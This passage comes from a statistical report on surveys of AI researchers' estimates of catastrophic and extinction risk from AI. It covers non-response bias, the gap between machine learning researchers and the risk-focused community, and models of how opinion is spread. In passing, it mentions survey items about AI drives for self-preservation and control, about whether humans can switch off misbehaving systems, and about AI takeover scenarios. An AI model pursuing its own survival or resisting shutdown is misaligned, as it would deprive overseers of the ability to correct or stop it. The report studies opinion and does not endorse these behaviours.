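Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got beyond this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result suggests that five minutes of reading a short argument seldom changes a researcher's mind, but the experiment did not test the effect of longer study.

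Field also asked how well participants knew four ideas from AI safety research. The alignment problem is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as their own survival. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

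| Idea | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Of the experts surveyed, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Some of the unfamiliarity comes from ordinary specialisation. About two in five participants knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, two standard ideas in machine learning.

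Field found that participants' opinions formed two clusters, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who leaned toward the first view also wanted advanced AI sooner and knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well.

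These clusters come from correlations between answers, which would look much the same if researchers were spread evenly between the two views, so they don't establish that researchers have split into two camps. Field also did not ask for probabilities, so nobody can check whether people with the "agent" view are the ones who would put the risk at 10% or more.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may have led some people to the literature, as with the ESPAI respondents. The safety researchers may also have strengthened the correlation, because they knew the ideas and rejected the claim that the risks are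 overstated. Very few safety researchers rated the statements, probably only seven. This report infers that number from their nine average ratings, which are all multiples of one-seventh.

The whole sample's answers are more direct evidence on whether only specialists are concerned. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and academics agreed about as strongly as the full sample. Yet 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements.

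## Non-response and evidence from other surveys

All these results describe only the people who answered, and more than five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond. If most of the non-respondents see little danger, the high-estimate minority makes up a smaller share of the field than of the sample.

The 2023 invitations went to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace and colleagues think this is about normal for a large expert survey. They cite Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

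A normal response rate can still hide a large error. For the share of researchers at 10% or more, the error is:

error = fraction who did not answer × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

In 2023, 85% of the researchers surveyed did not respond. The difference between their views and those of the respondents is unknown. If the two groups think alike, the 15% response rate does not bias the results.

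### How small or large the minority could be

On the any-cause question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If s is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, then:

share among everyone invited = 0.15 × 47% + 0.85 × s

The result is about 7% when s is 0% and about 92% when s is 100%. These are worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the non-respondents. The table shows some cases in between, and its last two columns give the response rates that would have produced each case. All the figures were calculated for this report.

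| Non-respondents who would say 10% or more | Share of everyone invited | Response rate of people at 10% or more | Response rate of people below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 100% | 9% |
| 10% | 16% | 45% | 9% |
| 20% | 24% | 29% | 11% |
| 30% | 33% | 22% | 12% |
| 40% | 41% | 17% | 14% |
| 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| 100% | 92% | 8% | 100% |

At least 7% of researchers in the field would give an estimate of 10% or more, whatever their colleagues think, because more than 1,200 people did so on one of the direct questions. The true share would be as low as 7% only if every researcher with a high estimate had taken the survey, and survey response is rarely that selective.

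The 20% case is a more realistic pessimistic scenario. It puts the minority at 24% of everyone invited, about half the published share. This would require researchers with high estimates to have replied at nearly three times the rate of the others. That would be a strong effect, but believable if people knew the survey's topic when they decided whether to take it.

The mean and median would also fall. If the average high answer and the average low answer were the same among non-respondents as among respondents, the mean for everyone invited would be between about 8% and 11%, compared with 16.2% in the sample. The median would probably drop below 5%. On the general question, a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If a fifth of non-respondents did too, only 40% of non-respondents would give 5% or more, too few to keep the overall median at 5%.

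### Why some researchers stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI will exist. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

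Dietterich's objection to the HLMI assumption applies to the general question but not to the direct ones, which produced the higher estimates. His refusal to answer matters more for non-response, because if many sceptics read the questions and left for the same reason, the sample is missing low estimates.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified, and thought it drew attention away from more urgent problems. His answers are in the data, but someone with his opinion might well ignore the next invitation.

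Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she seldom answers requests for work from strangers. She suspected that it would attract people who get less email, who tend to be junior, and people "keen to have their voices heard". She was right that respondents would skew junior, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This makes little difference to the results, because the highly cited researchers who did respond gave nearly the same answers as everyone else.

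Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection is about who counts as part of the field, so a higher response rate would not address it. Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the answers, but none of them specialises in ethics.

Other critics distrust the organisation itself. Its funders include backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, said more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". In the AI Impacts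 FAQ, she adds that the team has little reason to please anyone because funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

### What AI Impacts did about it

AI Impacts kept the survey invitation vague and did not mention risk, because people can only let their opinions on a topic affect whether they respond if they know what the topic is. The invitation did include some of the authors' names and affiliations and a link to earlier surveys, so curious recipients could find out more.

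In 2022, Grace tested whether the affiliations mattered by varying the logos on the invitations. Some invitations had no logo, while others had combinations of logos from organizations including Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of recipients responded to each combination of logos. Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and says that this was not a careful experiment, but it probably would have shown a large increase in responses if a familiar name had attracted many worried people.

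Even a vague invitation may attract people with particular attitudes. People who think the long-term future of AI is worth guessing about are more likely to open a survey on it than people who, like Dietterich, consider such guesses nearly worthless. The first group may also be more willing to assign substantial probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

The $50 payment gave people a reason to take part unrelated to their opinions. AI Impacts also wrote to researchers in advance, answered their questions and sent at least four reminders.

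In 2023, 95% of people who started the survey finished it, up from 73% in 2022. Grace argues that if the thought of extinction questions kept many people away, the questions themselves should have made others quit partway through, and this did not happen. The argument has some force, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and has been promised $50 has more reason to put up with a question they dislike than someone still deciding whether to start.

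The 2022 figures are more vulnerable to bias from dropout, because more than a quarter of participants left before the end of the survey, where AI Impacts put the direct questions. The apparent stability of those answers between 2022 and 2023 therefore depends on a small earlier sample that dropout may have biased.

Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey, left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace thinks many of them had probably left before reaching that page.

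In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link for explaining why. Of tens of thousands of people, 12 used it. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace takes this to suggest that such objections might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she considers that unlikely. Twelve volunteers are too few to settle the matter. She also notes that "don't have time" may partly reflect a person's views, since someone more worried might have found the time.

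### The comparison with non-respondents

AI Impacts also used public information to compare a random sample of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, citations, employer and the year they started their doctorate. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

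The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper describes most groups as responding "at similar rates", though some of these rates differ more than that phrase implies. Still, none of the differences suggests that the survey exaggerated the risk. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median on the extinction questions, and women made up only about a tenth of either group. Correcting for region would raise the estimates, if anything, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median.

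The comparison covers only publicly available characteristics, such as age, country and number of citations. It can rule out an error caused by having too few women or industry researchers, but it can't detect whether researchers who are worried about AI were more likely to reply than otherwise similar researchers who aren't.

### Why the median is safer than the tail

AI Impacts' defence mostly concerns the median of 5%, where it is strongest. The next table shows how each headline figure for the any-cause question would change if certain missing people had all answered 0%. The first case is Grace's worst case for people who dropped out or skipped the question. The second assumes that a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions and that the rest resembled the respondents. The third adds the 492 people who opened the survey and left. The means and shares were calculated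 for this report.

| Missing people, all counted as 0% | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Grace's worst case for dropouts and skipped questions | 5% | 14.6% | 42% |
| One in ten non-respondents | 5% | 14.8% | 43% |
| The 492 who opened the survey and left | 5% or slightly less | 13.8% | 40% |

The median hardly moves because so many answers are exactly 5%. Each added 0% lowers the other two figures, but the changes are modest, and the mean remains far above the median in all three cases. The upper tail would disappear only if non-response had removed many more low answers.

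Non-response could also affect the median. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would be below 5% (again a calculation from the published shares). A gap of about nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to change the survey's most quoted number. The median might fall only to 3% or 2%, but readers would probably take a headline figure of 2% quite differently from one of 5%.

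AI Impacts' best evidence against a difference in views between respondents and non-respondents is the median estimate of 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject. These respondents are the closest available stand-in for the people who never replied.

A median of 5% in this group is much weaker evidence about its high answers, because it would be the same whether nobody in the group or nearly half of it had answered 10% or more. The median of 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject is more helpful. At most half of them can have answered 10% or more, so at least about 44% of everyone else must have done so to bring the whole sample to 47%. This also supports the tail share, but it doesn't show how high the answers were. If all of that 44% had written exactly 10%, the mean for everyone else would be below 8%.

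The published results therefore do the least to rule out non-response bias in the mean, although the mean depends most on the people who might be overrepresented. AI Impacts could improve on this without a new survey by publishing the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more for each group whose median it has published. It could also compare people who replied to the first invitation with those who needed several reminders, since late respondents may resemble the people who never answered.

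Grace suggests a more direct test, paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If a random group offered $500 replied at 40% instead of 15%, and its share of high estimates fell from 47% to 35%, the survey would have a serious problem. If the share stayed the same, the people who replied only because of the larger payment would be as likely to give high estimates as those who would have replied anyway. She lists non-response among the survey's significant limitations, but finds it "implausible" that the remaining bias affects the results substantially.

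The audience at a public event on AI risk shows how much selection might raise estimates when people know exactly what the topic is, unlike ESPAI's respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% among attendees before the event, about three times the ESPAI figure for nearly the same question. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to the different population, a small addition to the wording, fixed answer bands and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

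### An earlier survey with a lower median

The worry about AI Impacts' sample would matter less if other surveys of much the same field had found the same distribution with different methods. The closest comparison is a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The survey went to all 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 (20%) responded. It also went to the 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016, and 84 of them replied.

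Across both groups, 373 people answered ESPAI's general question. Their median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with ESPAI's 5%. Their median for an "extremely good" outcome was 20%, the same as ESPAI's in 2016 and twice its figure in 2022 and 2023.

Most of them saw a weaker definition of HLMI, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas ESPAI's definition covers every task. The weaker definition probably does not explain the lower figure, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall outlook between the new respondents and the recontacted ones, who saw the ESPAI definition.

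The gap between 2% and 5% may also be smaller than it looks. At least half of the 2019 respondents gave 2% or less, while 42% of the 2023 respondents gave less than 5%. Moving as little as 8% of the sample from one side of 5% to the other could account for the difference between the medians. (The comparison is calculated here.)

The 2019 result is relevant to the suspicion about funders. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of ESPAI, also supported the work of Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the paper on the 2016 ESPAI. Their median was still lower than ESPAI's, so having similar backers and some of the same people does not by itself guarantee alarming results.

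Respondents to the 2019 survey had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. About 61% of all respondents answered the question about HLMI's effects, compared with 97% of participants in the 2023 ESPAI. The 2019 rate was low partly because a technical error had left some questions out of the form. Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of worrying bias.

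Respondents to this survey gave their own probabilities, so their individual answers can show how many gave high estimates. The median is not enough to show this, since a median of 2% is compatible with a mean anywhere from 1% to 51%. A fair comparison with ESPAI would need the share of this survey's respondents who gave estimates of 10% or more.

### Surveys that cannot show a tail

Several other surveys that often come up in the same discussions asked people to agree, disagree or choose an attitude. Grace and colleagues summarise two of them. One, the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, covered researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Of its respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

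Little can be inferred from how close that 36% is to the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may call it plausible, while another who puts it at 5% may not. Those who agreed could all have had a probability of 2% in mind, or 60%, and the result would be the same. The statement also covers disasters that humanity would survive, which should raise agreement, but it is limited to this century and to decisions made by AI, which should lower it.

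Participation was also low, at 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population, or about 5%. The same method as before gives worst-case bounds of 2% and 97% for the share of that population who would agree.

The Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors in 2023 how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty percent were extremely optimistic and 52% somewhat optimistic, while 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. These results are consistent with ESPAI's, though they look more reassuring. A professor could answer "somewhat optimistic" and still put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 20%. Most ESPAI participants were also optimistic on balance, and nearly half of those optimists gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance.

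O'Donovan and colleagues published a larger survey in 2025. According to Grace's comparison in the AI Impacts FAQ, it had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, which would be about 4,250. Its response rate was 4%, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace also objects that the team chose whom to invite in a way outsiders could not check, and did not report any effort to measure non-response bias. She runs the ESPAI, so she is not a neutral judge, but the 2025 survey's response rate was clearly lower.

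The extra respondents do little to make up for the lower response rate. For a result near 50%, going from 2,778 answers to 4,250 reduces the standard error from about 0.9 to 0.8 percentage points, while the drop in response rate from 15% to 4% widens the worst-case range from 85 points to 96 (both calculated here). Sampling error was already a minor problem at ESPAI's size, and a bigger sample does not reduce the larger uncertainty from non-response.

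Tech Brew (2025) covered what appears to be the same survey, comparing researchers' opinions with those of the British public on questions such as which data AI companies may use for training. A quarter of industry researchers would let companies train on anything publicly available, compared with 20% of the public. The authors concluded that AI researchers hold "a wide range of views", which a few powerful people, some of them heads of AI companies, drown out. These answers can show disagreement over policy, but not how many researchers think extinction is likely or how likely they think it is.

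### The autumn 2026 survey

Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Digital Journal, November 7) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

ESPAI has an earlier figure to set beside it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future:

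| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. A majority for slowing or stopping in 2026 would be a large change if both surveys had reached the same kind of researcher. But the ESPAI question concerned AI as a whole and had no option to stop, and people who would not want their own research to slow down may still favour a restriction on frontier systems alone. People who favour a pause also had more reason to reply if the invitation mentioned catastrophic risk or a pause.

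Even in a perfectly representative sample, a majority in favor of slowing AI development would not show how risk estimates are distributed. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may favor a slowdown because they consider that far too high for a technology under commercial pressure, or because they want more time to deal with job losses and misinformation. Another who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

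## Comparing researchers with the risk-focused community

People in the risk-focused community typically put the probability of an extinction-level outcome at several times the 5% median among machine learning researchers. But a large part of the field gives probabilities just as high, so the community may disagree with the typical researcher only in the way that many other researchers do.

### What the community's own surveys found

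In February 2026 the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

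An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran an earlier survey in May 2021. It went to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 replied. They estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%), and how likely this was to happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

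The spread in 2021 was even wider than at the Summit. One person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. On the question about AI systems that don't do what people intended, the MIRI respondents averaged 80% and the OpenAI respondents about 21%. The organiser had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the one in the first question above 10%. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations who took part, only 11 did.

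Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed much the same community in August 2020 and got lower figures. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 of the 135 researchers they invited, who worked in AI safety and governance, replied. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the median probability of a catastrophe from AI as about 10%, or about 5% within the next 50 years. One of the organisers later gave the corresponding means as 23% and 12%.

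| Community survey | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | The same, within 50 years | 75 | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | Drastic loss from too little safety research | 44 | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | Drastic loss from AI not doing what people intended | 44 | 30% | about 40% |
| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 59 | 25% | 34.1% |

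(The 2020 survey had 75 respondents in all, some of whom may have skipped a question.)

The 2020 and 2021 surveys were only nine months apart, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference. MIRI staff, the most pessimistic group, made up 19% of the 2021 respondents who named an employer and 2% of those in 2020. Respondents wrote their own figures in 2021, but in 2020 they picked from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. The organiser of the 2021 survey also suspected that some people gave higher answers because they knew the organiser's views.

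Even people who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about how it would happen. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios had led to it. The scenarios included a takeover by a single AI system, a war and deliberate misuse. The medians for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

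### The size of the gap

The size of the gap between machine learning researchers and the risk-focused community depends on which community survey is used, whether each group's answers are summarized by the median or the mean, and whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. The next table pairs each community survey with the ESPAI question closest to it in wording or date. The ratios and differences were calculated for this report.

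| Community survey | ESPAI question and wave | Gap between medians | Gap between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2026 | Any cause, 2023 | 25% and 5% (5 times, 20 points) | 34.1% and 16.2% (2.1 times, 17.9 points) |
| Summit, 2026 | Within 100 years, 2023 | 25% and 5% (5 times, 20 points) | 34.1% and 14.4% (2.4 times, 19.7 points) |
| AI not doing what people intended, 2021 | Loss of control, 2022 | 30% and 10% (3 times, 20 points) | 40% and 20.5% (2 times, 20 points) |
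| Existential catastrophe, 2020 | Any cause, 2022 | 10% and 5% (2 times, 5 points) | 23% and 15.7% (1.5 times, 7 points) |

The median estimate from the risk-focused community at the Summit is five times the field's median in ESPAI, while the community's mean is only about twice the field's. The lower ratio does not mean that more than half of the disagreement has disappeared, because the gap is 20 percentage points between the medians and 17.9 between the means. The mean is about 11 points above the median in ESPAI and about 9 points above it at the Summit. Adding similar amounts to a small number and a larger one brings their ratio closer to one but leaves the difference between them almost the same.

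Using means instead of medians therefore doesn't close the gap between researchers and the risk-focused community. The gap closes only if one compares the whole community with just the researchers who gave high estimates.

The Summit and ESPAI also differ in ways that have nothing to do with how worried the two groups are:

- **Date.** Researchers answered ESPAI in October 2023 and the Summit attendees answered 28 months later, after a great deal of progress in AI. Either group might have answered differently at the other time.
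- **Cause.** ESPAI's questions concern AI, whereas the Summit question covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. This raises the Summit figure by an unknown amount.
- **Deadline.** The Summit question stops at 2100, about 74 years ahead. ESPAI's any-cause question has no deadline and its 100-year question allows longer, so this difference lowers the Summit figure.
- **Disempowerment.** ESPAI asks about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, while the Summit question requires only that it be permanent. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of a permanent disempowerment that might not be bad at all.
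- **Sampling.** AI Impacts tried to invite everyone who had recently published at its six venues. The Summit's organisers chose whom to invite, and their figures leave out attendees who did not agree to publication.

Asking about extinction from all causes rather than from AI alone could make a large difference to the estimates. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19% from all causes and 5% from AI. Most attendees specialised in other dangers, so the gap is probably smaller at a meeting where AI is the main subject.

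The Summit's attendees also don't represent the whole community. One critic objected that the invitations favoured a single school of thought, which the critic estimated accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the attendees were a selected group. Even in a random sample, 59 answers this widely spread would give the mean a standard error of about 3 points (calculated here). That is too small to explain a gap of 18 points, but it makes small differences between the versions of the gap meaningless.

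### The argument that the gap lies within the field

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A large part of the field gives estimates far above the field's median.
2. Those estimates are about as high as the community's.
3. The typical researcher therefore disagrees with the community no more than with a large part of the field.
4. So the real division is within the field, and not between the field and the community.

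The published figures support the argument as far as the third step. The table compares the Summit attendees with the high-estimate minority on the any-cause question. The minority's average was calculated earlier from the published shares. Its other figures are calculated here, with the median estimated from the field's 75th percentile.

| | Whole field | High-estimate minority (47% of the field) | Summit attendees |
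|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 28.5% to 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Median | 5% | about 20% to 25% | 25% |
| Share at 70% or more | 5% | about 11% | 15% |
| Lowest answer | 0% | 10% | 5% |

The results match closely, even though the questions and dates differ. Nearly half of researchers in the field give answers that would be normal among Summit attendees.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. The high-estimate minority is selected for its high answers, so its average is bound to be well above the field's. Similarly, the taller half of a school's pupils may be as tall on average as its basketball team, even though the team is taller than the pupils as a whole.

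The same method works just as well in reverse. The quartiles of the Summit answers imply that the lower half of attendees averaged between 10% and 20%, which is close to the field's mean of 16.2%. By the reasoning in the fourth step, the gap would then be between the community's median and its lower tail, not between the community and the field.

A fair comparison compares each half of one group with the same half of the other. The ranges below were calculated for this report from the published medians, means and quartiles.

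| Average answer | Field, any-cause question | Summit attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 0% to 5% | about 10% to 20% |
| Upper half | about 27% to 32% | about 49% to 59% |

The gap between the risk-focused community and the researchers extends beyond the middle of the two distributions. The most worried attendees gave much higher estimates than the most worried researchers, and the same is true of the least worried in each group.

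Half of the Summit attendees answered 25% or more. On the 100-year question, the researchers' 75th percentile is at most 24.9%, so no more than a quarter of them answered that high. The same is true of the any-cause question, and on the general question about HLMI the share was one in ten. The loss-of-control question comes closer to the Summit result, since at least a quarter of the people who answered it gave 29% or more.

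The gap is therefore real, but many machine learning researchers share the risk-focused community's views on extinction risk. Those views are proportionally far more common within the community.

### How much the two groups overlap

Comparing the averages of two groups gives little information about how often their members would agree. Statisticians have several measures that compare the full distributions.

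One measure is the overlap, the proportion of the two distributions that coincides when one is drawn on top of the other. It is 100% if the groups answer identically and 0% if they have no answers in common. On the any-cause question, 53% of researchers answered below 10%. The Summit attendees' 25th percentile was 14%, so at most a quarter of them answered below 10%. At least 28% of the researchers' answers therefore have no counterpart at the Summit, and the overlap is at most about 72% (calculated here). No attendee answered below 5%, whereas 42% of researchers did on the general question.

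A more intuitive measure is the chance that a randomly chosen researcher gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen attendee. If the two groups had the same distribution, this chance would be slightly less than 50%, because some pairs would tie. The published figures put limits on the actual chance. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the share of attendees whose answers each part of the field can exceed, given the Summit's quartiles and the nine answers at 70% or more.

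| Researchers, any-cause question | Their answers | Share of attendees they exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 0% to 5% | none |
| Next 3% | 5% to just under 10% | 0% to 25% |
| Next 22% | 10% to about 19–24% | 0% to 50% |
| Next 20% | about 19–24% to 70% | 25% to 85% |
| Highest 5% | 70% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

Weighting each row by the size of its group gives a 9% to 34% chance that a researcher is more worried than a Summit attendee. If answers are spread fairly evenly within each row, the chance is about one in five.

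Variance, the square of the standard deviation, gives a result more favourable to the claim. The standard deviation is 23 points in the field and 24.2 at the Summit. If an analyst pooled equal numbers from the two groups, the total variance would be the average variance within them plus the variance between their means:

within groups: (23² + 24.2²) ÷ 2 = 557

between groups: (17.9 ÷ 2)² = 80

The difference between the groups accounts for 80 of the total variance of 637, or about 13% (calculated here). The other 87% is disagreement within each group. Knowing that someone attends the Summit raises the best guess at their answer by 18 points, but the guess will still usually be far off.

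This supports a weaker version of the claim, that the disagreement about extinction is mostly within the groups. The gap between the groups may still be important, and the figures could look quite different if compared as ratios instead of percentage points.

### One kind of researcher or two

The claim could also mean, more literally, that the field is a mixture of two groups, one that thinks like the risk-focused community and one that sees hardly any danger. The median would then come from the second group and the upper tail from the first.

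It is easy to work out how large the first kind would have to be. Suppose its members average 34%, like the Summit attendees, and everyone else averages r. If w is the share of the field that resembles the community, then:

16.2 = 34w + r(1 − w), so w = (16.2 − r) ÷ (34 − r)

If the rest of the field averages 5%, w is 39%. If it averages 2%, w is 44%. (These shares are calculated here, as are the checks that follow.)

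Such a mixture agrees fairly well with the other published results. If 39% of the field answered like the Summit attendees, about 6% of all researchers would give 70% or more, compared with about 5% in the survey. At least a fifth would give 25% or more, which is compatible with the survey, where at most a quarter did. Most of the 39% would have to be people who agree with the community but don't work in it, since AI safety researchers make up at most about a tenth of respondents.

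A good fit is weak evidence, however, if a simpler explanation fits as well. The simplest is that researchers' opinions vary continuously, with no division into kinds, and thin out towards the top of the scale. The beta distribution is a standard family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The height of the curve at a probability x is proportional to x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1), and the two numbers α and β determine its shape. For a given mean m and standard deviation s they are:

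k = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

α = mk

β = (1 − m)k

Answers to the 100-year question have a mean of 0.144 and a standard deviation of 0.222, which makes k about 1.50, α about 0.22 and β about 1.28 (calculated here). The resulting curve is highest near zero and falls continuously from there. Only its mean and standard deviation come from the survey, so the rest of its shape is a prediction that can be checked.

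| | Beta curve | ESPAI, within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Median | about 3% | 5% |
| 75th percentile | just under 20% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Share at 10% or more | 35% | 41% |
| Share at 25% or more | 21% | 25% at most |

The curve is slightly too low in the middle, and heaping on round numbers could explain most of that. If people's opinions followed this curve and everyone rounded to the nearest multiple of five, a person who believed 3% would write 5%, and one who believed 8% would write 10%. The median would then be 5%, and the share at 10% or more would be 39%.

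A single curve with two adjustable numbers therefore reproduces the low median, the high mean and the long upper tail without assuming a second kind of researcher. The published summaries don't rule out a mixture, though, because two overlapping groups can together look very like one skewed curve. A clear dip between low and high estimates in the anonymised answers might point to two groups, but respondents' preference for round numbers would leave gaps in any case. Evidence that people with high estimates also differed sharply from the rest in other ways, such as which arguments they accept, would be more informative.

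If researchers fall into two distinct groups, a 5% median describes hardly anyone's opinion, and it makes little sense to argue about whether "the field" agrees with the community. If opinion varies continuously, many researchers are somewhere between the sceptics and the community, and a small change in everyone's opinion could move many estimates past 10% or 25%.

### Comparisons within a single study

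Much of the uncertainty about the gap comes from comparing separate surveys. Two studies avoided this by asking different groups the same question at about the same time.

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their question was nearly the same as ESPAI's general one, but they called the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also defined HLMI more loosely, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

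| Group | Answers | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The two groups of conference attendees averaged about 22%, and the other two groups about 7% (calculated here from the group means). This gap of about 15 points is close to the one between the Summit and ESPAI, although it comes from a single questionnaire more than a decade earlier.

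Neither conference group was the risk-focused community itself. Most people at the conferences on general intelligence did technical work and were committed to building general AI, while many at the philosophy conference were critical of claims that progress would be easy. One of the two general intelligence meetings dealt with impacts and risks, but only seven of the 111 participants came for that alone. High estimates of catastrophe were evidently common among people who were interested in general AI but disagreed about its prospects.

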